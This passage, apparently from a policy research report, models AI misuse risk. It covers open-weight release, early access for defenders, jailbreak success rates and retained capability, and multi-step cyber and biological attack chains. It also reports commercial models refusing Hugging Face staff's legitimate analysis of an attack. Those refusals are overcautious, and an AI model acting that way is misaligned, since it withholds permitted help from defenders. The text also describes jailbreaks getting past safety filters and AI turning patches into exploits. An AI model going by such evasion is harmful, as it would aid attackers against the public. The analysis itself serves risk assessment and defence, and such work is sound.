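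Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanisms, so the shares are not probabilities. The share for controlled access rises from 8% with narrow input ranges to 32% with wide ones. It also rises with the amount of opportunistic misuse, from 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of that input's range to 38% in the highest.

The large difference between the two kinds of open release may seem odd, because Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove any safeguards built into open weights. But default safeguards can still deter casual users who don't know how to remove them or don't care enough to try. In the simplified version they are worth having if

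δ*m* + ρ*I* > *F* + *B*

Here *m* is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards, and δ is the share of it that safeguards deter. *I* is the extra one-time loss from releasing the model without them. *F* is the yearly protection lost because safeguards hinder defenders, and *B* is the yearly loss of other benefits. With Commey's baseline inputs, and assuming a unit of defensive capability prevents a unit of harm, the safeguards are worthwhile if δ exceeds about a third.

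Commey sets δ at 62%, which looks high given how easily FAR.AI got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards. But FAR.AI's testers were trying to get past them, and some casual users would probably give up at the first refusal, so the true figure is unknown.

Most of the argument about who is delayed depends on the assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. That assumption fits theft, which helps only the thief, much better than it fits an open-weight release, which everybody can download on the same day. After such a release, the two sides differ in how quickly they can put the model to use. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which may be easier for a criminal gang to rent than for a small hospital. Commey finds that releasing a model to both sides at once is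 better than giving defenders a head start, but only if defenders turn it into working protection before sophisticated adversaries can use it.

Safeguards have hindered a defender in at least one real case. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The staff then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with a copy of GLM-5.2 that they ran themselves. Commey warns that nobody has published a matched comparison, so the case doesn't show how often this happens or how long the refusals delayed the analysis.

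### A head start for defenders

Giving a new model to defenders first works only if they finish their preparations before attackers get something equivalent. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, Commey shows that the chance of a real head start is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose adversaries need six months on average to find a substitute (λ = 2). With a six-month window, defenders who need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) have a 50% chance of being ready first, and defenders who need two years have a 14% chance. An endless window would raise the faster defenders' chance only to 56%. These figures assume a constant λ, which means adversaries could find a substitute as early as the first week. Quick defenders would have a better chance if open models always arrived on schedule.

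*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to study how long the window should be. An AI developer moves first, choosing the number of weeks for which only the defender has the new model. The defender and an attacker then race to deal with the same software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to break in), or work backwards from the released patch.

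Each week, each side attempts one step, and the model it uses determines the chance of success. Landolt and colleagues took these chances from a panel of five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1. The table converts some of the panel's averages into the expected time for a single flaw when both sides use the same model. It leaves out the route through the released patch.

| Model both sides use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender releases a patch |
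|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

Better models speed up both sides, but users still take nine weeks to install the patch. In the full game, attacks become about a quarter more frequent as the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and the defender's welfare hardly changes (−13.8 to −13.2). If the attacker has to stay one generation behind, attacks fall by about a quarter and the defender's welfare rises to −9.5. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides' capabilities matters, and the level they share does not. This conclusion depends on their estimates. If patches were installed immediately, for example, a higher shared level might well help the defender.

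In the game, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks when there are two flaws to fix and around 12 weeks when there is one. These lengths depend on the cost of delay to the developer, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume. Some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations for each new model, so there is a stronger case for having a window than for any particular length.

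The result depends on the attacker getting a better model only when this developer releases one. If an open-weight equivalent appears after four months, attackers can use it for the last seven weeks or so of a 24-week window, and withholding the developer's model for those weeks costs the developer money without protecting anyone. If open-weight models lag by six or seven months, the whole window ends before an equivalent appears. The recommended window is about as long as the lag, so a modestly shorter lag would reduce the time during which withholding the model helps.

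The game also has only one defender, who always gets the new model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, helped Mozilla fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the project, points out that excluded firms and independent researchers had considerably weaker tools.

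Attackers can also learn from a patch before the defender releases it to users, which the game doesn't allow. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, using fixes that were already public but that users had not yet received.

Early access achieves little if defenders don't use the time. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, combines early access with liability for harm. In the paper, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs those it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. A longer window gives the bank more time before attacks can begin, and greater liability makes the bank work harder during that time.

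Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability. An attacker who expects the bank to repair flaws quickly will hurry to find one first. Suppose greater liability makes the bank spend an extra $3 million. If the attacker behaved as before, this would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but because the attacker hurries, it prevents only $2 million, which is less than the extra spending. During an exclusive window the attacker has no access and cannot respond by hurrying, so a longer window justifies at least as much liability, and with a long enough window full liability is best.

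Here, if AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, early access for defenders becomes worthwhile in more situations, but the best length for the early-access window may stay the same or shrink. In Landolt and colleagues' game, by contrast, a larger jump in capability from one model to the next lengthens the best window, because it widens the gap between a defender who has the new model and an attacker who doesn't.

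Both of Gans's main results depend on how the attacker reacts. An attacker who did not foresee the repairs would have no reason to hurry, and one with an open-weight substitute would not be shut out during the window. Gans also assumes that the software starts with few flaws, which may not be true of an old banking system.

### Restriction or resilience

If the protection lasts only as long as the lag, one response is to lengthen the lag or make it permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for preventing malicious actors from ever getting catastrophically dangerous AI. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure their models' weights against theft, and safeguards would include identity checks on customers. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, takes the milder position that developers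 may publish weights, but only as far as a rigorous risk assessment supports it.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists cause mass deaths, but replies in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restriction can't last. The cost of building the most advanced model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. If a dangerous model costs $100 million to build and the cost falls by two thirds every year, it will cost about $1.2 million after four years and about $5,000 after nine. By then, a regulator would have to watch anyone with a good computer instead of a few companies.

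Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until any large plot of land contained enough. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. She would instead treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Preparations could include better cybersecurity or stockpiles of protective equipment. The buffer can be longer than the lag if developers can forecast a dangerous ability before any model has it.

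Supporters of restriction can answer that a temporary delay is valuable when defenders are slow. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues on the other side that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. That is true of software that updates itself, but a hospital that takes a year to install an update gets the benefit a year late.

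Toner largely accepts this case for delay. She supports keeping the most advanced models private for a while and releasing open equivalents months or years later. She also finds that many people who call for restriction mean a delay of only a year or two. She disagrees with those who want to block access indefinitely and neglect preparation because they expect the block to hold.

Toner acknowledges a weakness in her plan. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive together, leaving too little time to prepare for any of them. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking. This is probably the best argument for caution about releases, because a developer can add safeguards to a hosted model when such a technique appears but can do nothing about copies of an open one. Toner's best answer is that restricting releases doesn't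 affect models people have already downloaded, whereas better defences work against attackers using any model.

The value of restriction therefore depends on which defenders need the time. Landolt and colleagues put the software industry's average time to fix a flaw at about 63 days, well within a lag of six or seven months. Hospitals take an average of 471 days, according to a figure cited by Guo and colleagues, so the lag would have to more than double to give them enough time.

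## From a successful jailbreak to actual harm

Attackers need time too, because someone who has got past a model's safeguards, or found a model that has none, still has to act on its answers to cause harm. *H*, the chance that an attacker who has got this far causes harm, can stay low because the jailbreak makes the answers worse or because the attacker fails at a later step. A more capable model's answers are less likely to suffer from the jailbreak, but how much the model helps with the later steps depends on what they are.

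### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbroken model can agree to help and then give wrong answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss as a share of the model's ordinary accuracy. If a model without safeguards gets a share *B* of questions right, and a jailbroken one gets a share *J* right of those it agrees to answer, then

jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*)/*B*

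A fall from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%.

It takes an expert to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. "The Jailbreak Tax" therefore made models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke them and checked their answers. Some of the eight jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst cut it by 92% in mathematics. How often a jailbreak got past a model's refusals had little to do with how much accuracy the model lost.

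Larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones in this study. But it compared only three sizes of Llama 3.1, and the two larger ones began with nearly the same accuracy on school mathematics (94% and 95%), so an effect of capability would have been hard to detect.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* covers a wider range, with five Claude models and 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. Averaged over five benchmarks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken and Opus 4.6, reasoning at length, lost 7.7%, so they kept about 67% and 92%. A more capable model therefore starts out more accurate and also keeps more of its accuracy. At these rates, a new model that is 1.5 times as accurate as an old one in ordinary use could be about 2.1 times as accurate once jailbroken.

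The strongest jailbreak in the study got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filters, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under it. Most of the other jailbreaks can't get past the current filters, so the average accuracy loss is a poor guide to the loss from the attacks that matter most. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers arguing that a model is safe not to assume that jailbreaks will make its answers worse.

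Jailbreaks may still reduce performance on longer tasks. Across all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the benchmark that needs the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needs the most. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Small losses would compound over a task with many steps. If a jailbreak makes each step 7.7% less likely to succeed, ten successes in a row become 55% less likely. With a 33.1% reduction per step, they become 98% less likely.

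### Why a chain of steps can look like a threshold

The same multiplication applies to everything an attacker has to do after getting the answers. If every step must succeed, the chance of completing *n* steps is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the chance of success at that step, given success at all the earlier ones. The table shows what happens when ten steps improve together, first alone and then with an eleventh, physical step that AI can't improve.

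| Success at each of ten steps | All ten succeed | All ten and a physical step fixed at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Raising each step's chance of success from 50% to 90% raises the whole chain's from 0.1% to 35%. An observer who counts only completed attacks would see almost none for most of that improvement, and then many. But no row of the table marks a threshold. At every level, making each step 1% more likely to succeed makes the whole chain about 10% more likely to succeed. An observer who measured each step separately would see the improvement before completed attacks became common.

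Any threshold here is the point at which the chance of harm reaches the highest level considered acceptable. If that limit is 1%, the ten-step chain reaches it when each step succeeds 63% of the time. With the physical step added, the other steps must each succeed 79% of the time to reach the same limit. The chain with the physical step can never exceed a 10% chance of success, however good the model becomes, so it has no threshold if the limit is above 10%.

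A fixed bottleneck like the physical step keeps the risk low, but the risk can still grow just as fast in proportion. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the total by about 357 with or without that step.

A step is less of a bottleneck if attackers can retry it. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so three tries raise a 10% chance to 27%. Three tries at each of the ten 50% steps would raise the chance of completing the whole chain from 0.1% to 26% without any improvement in the model. Retrying is usually easy for someone attacking a computer, but in a laboratory it can take weeks of work and require fresh materials.

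### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues estimated chains like this for nine kinds of attack in their cyber risk models of December 2025. They split each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what hackers do, and used incident data and expert review to set a baseline with little or no AI. Human and simulated experts then estimated how AI would change the chance of success at each step, based on its results on two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench. The team repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the yearly damage.

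With the best AI available at the time, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine models. With an AI that reliably completes every benchmark task, it was significantly higher still. Across the models, AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse.

The help improved three of the fourteen tactics in the chain the most: getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. If the steps in between improve less, they become the bottleneck.

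Murray and colleagues' warning against basing decisions on the exact numbers applies here too. Where the researchers could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' estimates of total risk were lower than the human experts', and the gap grew as the tasks got harder. The simulated estimates may therefore be too low for the most capable AI, where forecasts matter most.

An AI could also complete every benchmark task and still not be a perfect hacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI had reached about 93% on Cybench but solved no more than 5 of 47 BountyBench tasks at the first attempt. So by July 2026, AI was close to the most advanced case in the cyber models if judged by Cybench, but far from it if judged by BountyBench.

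### Turning the chain into a capability limit

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum policy threshold that every company shares and outsiders can check. They first calculate the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the yearly number of attempts, the chance of completing the chain and the average damage. They then multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access.

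Their central estimate is that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion. To keep the increase below $1 billion, restrictions and safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

The proposed limit does not depend on those dollar figures. A model reaches the limit when it first completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed test setup. The collected results show why this point was chosen.

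| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The number of complete runs stayed at zero while the models were getting steadily further, as one would expect when a run requires every step to succeed. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one 95% of the time to finish 20% of its runs, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%.

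Anterola and colleagues argue that a threshold between no successful runs and some is harder to dispute than one at, say, 5%. But a model is more likely to cross that threshold the more runs it is given. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs on average has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 79% chance in thirty. To guard against a lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, a single success meets that condition, so it adds no protection. Testers must fix the number of runs in advance, and that choice partly determines where the threshold falls.

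The token budget matters in the same way. Success in the simulated attack rises with the budget and has not yet levelled off, so a model that never finishes the attack with 100 million tokens may finish it with more.

The harm calculation is much less settled, because Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, success rates and effects of restricted access themselves, as placeholders for better data. Measurements, such as how often identity checks admit the wrong customer, are scattered across many sources, and some may not be public. In one of their chains, varying just two steps within a plausible range moves the overall chance of success from about 5% to 12%.

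For biological weapons, they conclude that nobody can set such a limit yet. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI already gives close to its maximum help with planning, but obtaining materials, preparing a weapon and delivering it still depend on physical access and practical skill. They propose applying the limit when experts judge that AI substantially raises the chance of completing all six stages (doubling it, for example) and that the increase comes from those harder stages. The estimates needed for this don't exist. Estimates for cybercrime can be checked against records of past crimes, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to compare an estimate with.

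The closest available measure comes from Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people write plans. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but testers judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and they did not test whether participants could carry out the plans.

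### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of part of the work that comes after the plan. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

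The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI seems to have helped with some steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added after seeing the results, AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The DNA task was a bottleneck. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice couldn't recognise these errors.

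Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. Some of the skills involved, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from video than from text.

Tasks on a computer gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices did not use them as well as they could have. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The two studies used different tasks and models, but one would expect this contrast if AI removes the informational part of the work and leaves the manual part.

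The laboratory trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result for the core tasks is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter of the internet group's to AI raising it 2.6-fold.

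The conditions also differed from those of a real attack, some making the work easier and others making it harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials in secret or combine the tasks into one project. But they worked only four hours a day and couldn't ask anyone for help, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Newer models may give better advice, and people are becoming more used to getting advice from AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

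### What experts expect of biological risk

Before the trial, many experts thought better models would raise the danger considerably. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. A summary from the Forecasting Research Institute gives the median expert's answers.

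| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The measures in the last row remove about 90% of the added risk. Besides protection against jailbreaks, experts were to assume that the leading models are closed and that the law requires companies selling synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. This screening makes a physical step harder for everyone, whichever model they use. The published summary does not separate its effect from that of the model safeguards, so it is unclear from the figures how much the safeguards would achieve alone. The safeguards would presumably achieve less once open-weight models offered the same help.

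In the second and third rows, experts gave a higher estimate for AI scoring well on a written test than for half of all non-experts being able to make a virus, even though the test score seems less alarming. Perhaps they took the score as a sign of other abilities. Most of them expected AI to reach it only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. As METR (2026) explains, scores like this led to the laboratory trial, because nobody knew whether AI that scored well could give a novice practical help.

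Forecasters had also expected AI to help more in that trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict its result. The median prediction was that 12% of participants without AI would finish the core tasks, and 27% of those with it. Among those who answered again after learning the true figures, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

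The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the study in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in the novices' success rate only roughly doubled the risk. This would make sense if about a third of the original risk depended on what novices can do in a laboratory. The rest could come from things their skill doesn't affect, including accidents in professional laboratories, which the question covered. Under the same assumption, the risk would be 1.2% if half of the novices succeeded with AI, close to the forecasters' estimate of 1.3%.

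GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concentrates on attacks by lone terrorists and finds a steeper rise. It uses a chain of six factors, from the number of people with the means and intent to the number who might die. It estimates that if AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also does well in a study of how such an attack would work in practice, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI describes the uncertainty as high, and reviewers of the report arrived at similar median figures.

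### Can bottlenecks keep the change gradual?

The laboratory trial fits the view that better AI will change the danger slowly. On this view, an attacker needs more than information, the other steps improve only as fast as equipment, training and practice do, and society adapts in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defending email inboxes instead of restricting models relies on such adaptation, and so does Toner's adaptation buffer. The experts' figure of 0.4% suggests that adaptation could work even against a serious biological threat, provided that governments and companies adopt the measures.

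But defenders have to adapt fast enough to keep up with rising capability. In the ten-step example, raising each step from 50% to 90% multiplies the chance of success by 357. Defenders who halve the attackers' chance every year would need between eight and nine years to offset that increase. Capability can rise faster in computing, where an attack may have no physical steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished the 32-step network attack, while Mythos Preview, released in April, finished it in six of ten runs.

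Defenders also have AI, but Anterola and colleagues leave this out of their main calculation. About 73% of the added harm they predict comes from mass, low-skill attacks such as phishing, where they think AI-based defences are most mature. If those defences cancelled all of that harm, about $18 billion a year would remain. There is therefore reason to expect that defenders' adaptation will reduce the damage a good deal but not eliminate it.

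For biology, the main reply is that automation could remove the physical bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues cite an AI system that helps non-specialists design gene-editing experiments, and another that designed 92 antibody fragments, which researchers confirmed in the laboratory. A third guides laboratory work through smart glasses and robots. Other researchers dispute that hands-on skill is still much of a barrier, because current models can explain more of it than people assumed. None of this work shows AI taking a weapons project from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues claim only that the barriers are real today and eroding, so anyone who relies on them has to keep checking that they still hold.

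The order in which the steps improve greatly affects how suddenly the overall chance of success rises. Suppose automation raises the success rate of the physical step from 10% to 90%. If the other ten steps each still succeed half the time, the overall chance rises from 0.01% to 0.09%, which few people would notice. If AI has already raised each of those ten steps to 99%, the same advance raises the overall chance from 9% to 81%. The eventual change can therefore be more sudden if one step remains a bottleneck for years while the others improve. During those years, the number of successful attacks would give little warning, and tests of the physical step would be much more informative.

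## Which assumptions produce a threshold

A difficult physical step, good safeguards, or a shortage of attackers can each keep the danger low for years, and each may stop doing so at a different time. The small model below combines these mechanisms. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, so its percentages are not predictions about real systems, but it shows which assumptions must hold for a failure threshold to appear.

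### One model, three kinds of attacker

Let capability *x* run from 0 to 4. After evading the safeguards, an attacker has to complete five equally hard steps, and succeeds at each with probability

*q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The chance of harm after evasion is *H* = *q*⁵. It rises from 3% at *x* = 0 to 91% at *x* = 4, faster than the chance of success at each step, as with any chain of steps.

The chance of evasion, *E*, starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Its log-odds then change by *s* with each unit of capability:

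ln(*E*/(1 − *E*)) = ln(1/19) + *sx*

If safeguards improve with the model but attackers don't, *s* is −1. If both improve at the same rate, *s* is 0 and evasion stays at 5%. If attackers improve faster than safeguards, *s* is +1. The table gives the risk per attempt, *E* × *H*.

| Capability *x* | Harm after evasion | Attackers stay fixed | Attackers keep pace | Attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
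| 0 | 3.1% | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 21% | 0.40% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.37% | 2.7% | 15% |
| 3 | 78% | 0.20% | 3.9% | 40% |
| 4 | 91% | 0.09% | 4.6% | 68% |

Risk rises at first whatever the attackers do. For a small increase in *x*, the proportional change in risk is

5(1 − *q*) + *s*(1 − *E*)

The term 5(1 − *q*) is the extra help that a better model gives once someone has evaded the safeguards. It is 2.5 at *x* = 0 but only 0.09 at *x* = 4. The term *s*(1 − *E*) is the change in evasion, and it always lies between −1 and 1. When a model is weak, improving safeguards therefore can't offset how much more useful it becomes. When a model is strong, it can become only slightly more useful, so whether risk rises or falls depends almost entirely on *s*. Risk could therefore rise among early models even if safeguards eventually improve enough to make it fall.

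### Where risk passes the limit

Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 1% per attempt. Risk passes this limit at *x* = 0.97 if attackers keep pace and at *x* = 0.61 if they gain. If they stay fixed, risk peaks at 0.43% near *x* = 1.4 and never reaches the limit.

These are tolerance crossings, so they move when the limit changes. At a limit of 10%, the risk from attackers who gain crosses the limit at *x* = 1.72. The risk from attackers who keep pace never does, because it can't exceed the 5% who evade the safeguards. At a limit of 0.3%, even fixed attackers pose too much risk between about *x* = 0.5 and *x* = 2.4, so the safeguards would become inadequate at one level of capability and adequate again at a higher one.

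Risk can rise without crossing a threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about the gap between what AI can do and what people can control. This gap can widen while existing safeguards still have an adequate margin, and it may already be unsafe even if it stays the same.

Risk reaches the 1% limit unless the log-odds of evasion fall by more than about 0.51 with each unit of capability (*s* < −0.51). If they fall by 0.45, risk exceeds 1% between *x* = 1.6 and *x* = 3.2 and then drops back. Risk can therefore exceed the limit for a while even if safeguards improve with every new model.

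The capability-gap curve gives a rough idea of what this requires of attackers. Panfilov and colleagues found a median slope of 1.73 between the gap and the log-odds of attack success. Suppose *x* is measured on their scale, and attackers improve at a fraction *r* of the rate at which models do. Then

*s* = −1.73(1 − *r*)

Attackers create a threshold if *r* exceeds about 0.7. With a slope of 1, which is closer to what the same study found for reasoning models, *r* only has to exceed about 0.5. These fractions combine a measured slope with an invented chain of steps, so they are not forecasts. But they suggest that attackers can defeat a safeguard without fully keeping pace, because the model is becoming more useful to them at the same time.

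If an attack also requires a physical step that succeeds 10% of the time, however good the model is, every risk in the table falls to a tenth. The risk from attackers who keep pace with the safeguards then stays below 0.5%, so it never passes 1%. Only attackers who gain on the safeguards still produce a threshold, with their risk passing 1% at *x* = 1.72 instead of 0.61.

Shared failures have the opposite effect. If some common weakness keeps evasion from falling below 2%, then against fixed attackers, improving safeguards reduce evasion only to that floor, while *H* keeps rising. Risk passes 1% at *x* = 1.9 and approaches 2%, whereas without the floor it would be falling.

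### Counting the attempts

A limit on risk per attempt does not limit how many people try. Suppose there are ten attempts a year at *x* = 0, and the number doubles with each unit of capability. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks a year, calculated without the physical step or the floor on evasion.

| Capability *x* | Attempts a year | Attackers stay fixed | Attackers keep pace | Attackers gain |
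|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.16 | 3.1 | 32 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.14 | 7.3 | 108 |

Ten attempts a year at a 1% risk each give an average of 0.1 successes a year, which can serve as a limit on the total. Fixed attackers exceed this limit from *x* = 1.25, although their risk per attempt always stays below 0.5%. Attackers who keep pace cross it at 0.67, compared with 0.97 for the 1% limit per attempt, and attackers who gain cross it at 0.48, compared with 0.61.

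With fixed attackers, the odds of evasion fall by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of capability. If attempts double with each unit, the total number of successful evasions eventually declines, but if they triple, it keeps rising.

In the examples so far, the number of attempts has grown smoothly. Suppose instead that there are ten identical attackers, who each make one attempt a year if the chance of success exceeds 2%, the break-even point if an attempt costs $1,000 and the prize is $50,000. If the attackers stay fixed, none ever attacks. If they keep pace, none attacks until *x* = 1.6, and then all ten do, so the expected number of successes jumps from zero to 0.2 a year.

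The jump in this regime change occurs at the same point whatever limit society sets, but it becomes a gradual slope if attackers' costs vary widely. A similar switch can occur in the timing of attacks if the value of a stored jailbreak grows exponentially rather than linearly.

Suppose the attackers also share jailbreaks, so that evasion is 5% when nobody is attacking and 20% when all ten are. Two outcomes are now stable between *x* = 0.54 and *x* = 1.6. An attacker who starts alone has less than a 2% chance of success and stays out, but if all ten are attacking, each has more than a 2% chance and continues. At *x* = 1, the same model, safeguards and attackers can produce either no successful attacks or about 0.4 a year, depending on whether attacks were already under way. Evasion of 5% is low enough to prevent attacks from starting, but to stop them once they are under way, the developer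 has to reduce evasion from 20% to below 9.6%.

### The assumptions side by side

An unguarded substitute produces a different sort of threshold. Suppose an open-weight model stays one unit of capability behind the guarded one. For someone who uses it, the chance of harm is *q*⁵ with *x* − 1 in place of *x*, which passes 1% when the guarded model reaches *x* = 0.59. Even perfect safeguards on the guarded model would not change that point.

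The table summarizes these results and also shows the difference between safeguards that take up attackers' time once and those that do so on every request. The limit is 1% per attempt unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption | Result | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stay fixed | Risk peaks at 0.43%, then falls | No threshold |
| Attackers keep pace | Risk passes 1% at *x* = 0.97 and levels off below 5% | Tolerance crossing |
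| Attackers gain | Risk passes 1% at *x* = 0.61 and approaches 100% | Tolerance crossing |
| A physical step succeeds 10% of the time | All risks are ten times lower | Removes the crossing if attackers keep pace, delays it if they gain |
| A shared weakness keeps evasion at 2% or more | Fixed attackers pass 1% at *x* = 1.9 | Creates a tolerance crossing |
| Attempts double with each unit of capability | Fixed attackers exceed 0.1 successes a year from *x* = 1.25 | Creates a crossing in total risk |
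| Identical attackers wait for a 2% chance of success | If they keep pace, all enter at *x* = 1.6 | Regime change |
| Attackers' costs vary widely | They enter one by one | Turns the regime change into a tolerance crossing |
| Active attackers share jailbreaks | Two outcomes are possible from *x* = 0.54 to 1.6 | Regime change that depends on past events |
| An open-weight model is one unit behind | Risk from that model passes 1% at *x* = 0.59 | Crossing that safeguards can't prevent |
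| Evasion takes a one-off delay that 99% of attackers won't accept | Risk stays at or below 1% | No threshold |
| Evasion slows every request by a fixed factor | A capable enough model makes up for the delay | Tolerance crossing if the unslowed risk can rise far enough |

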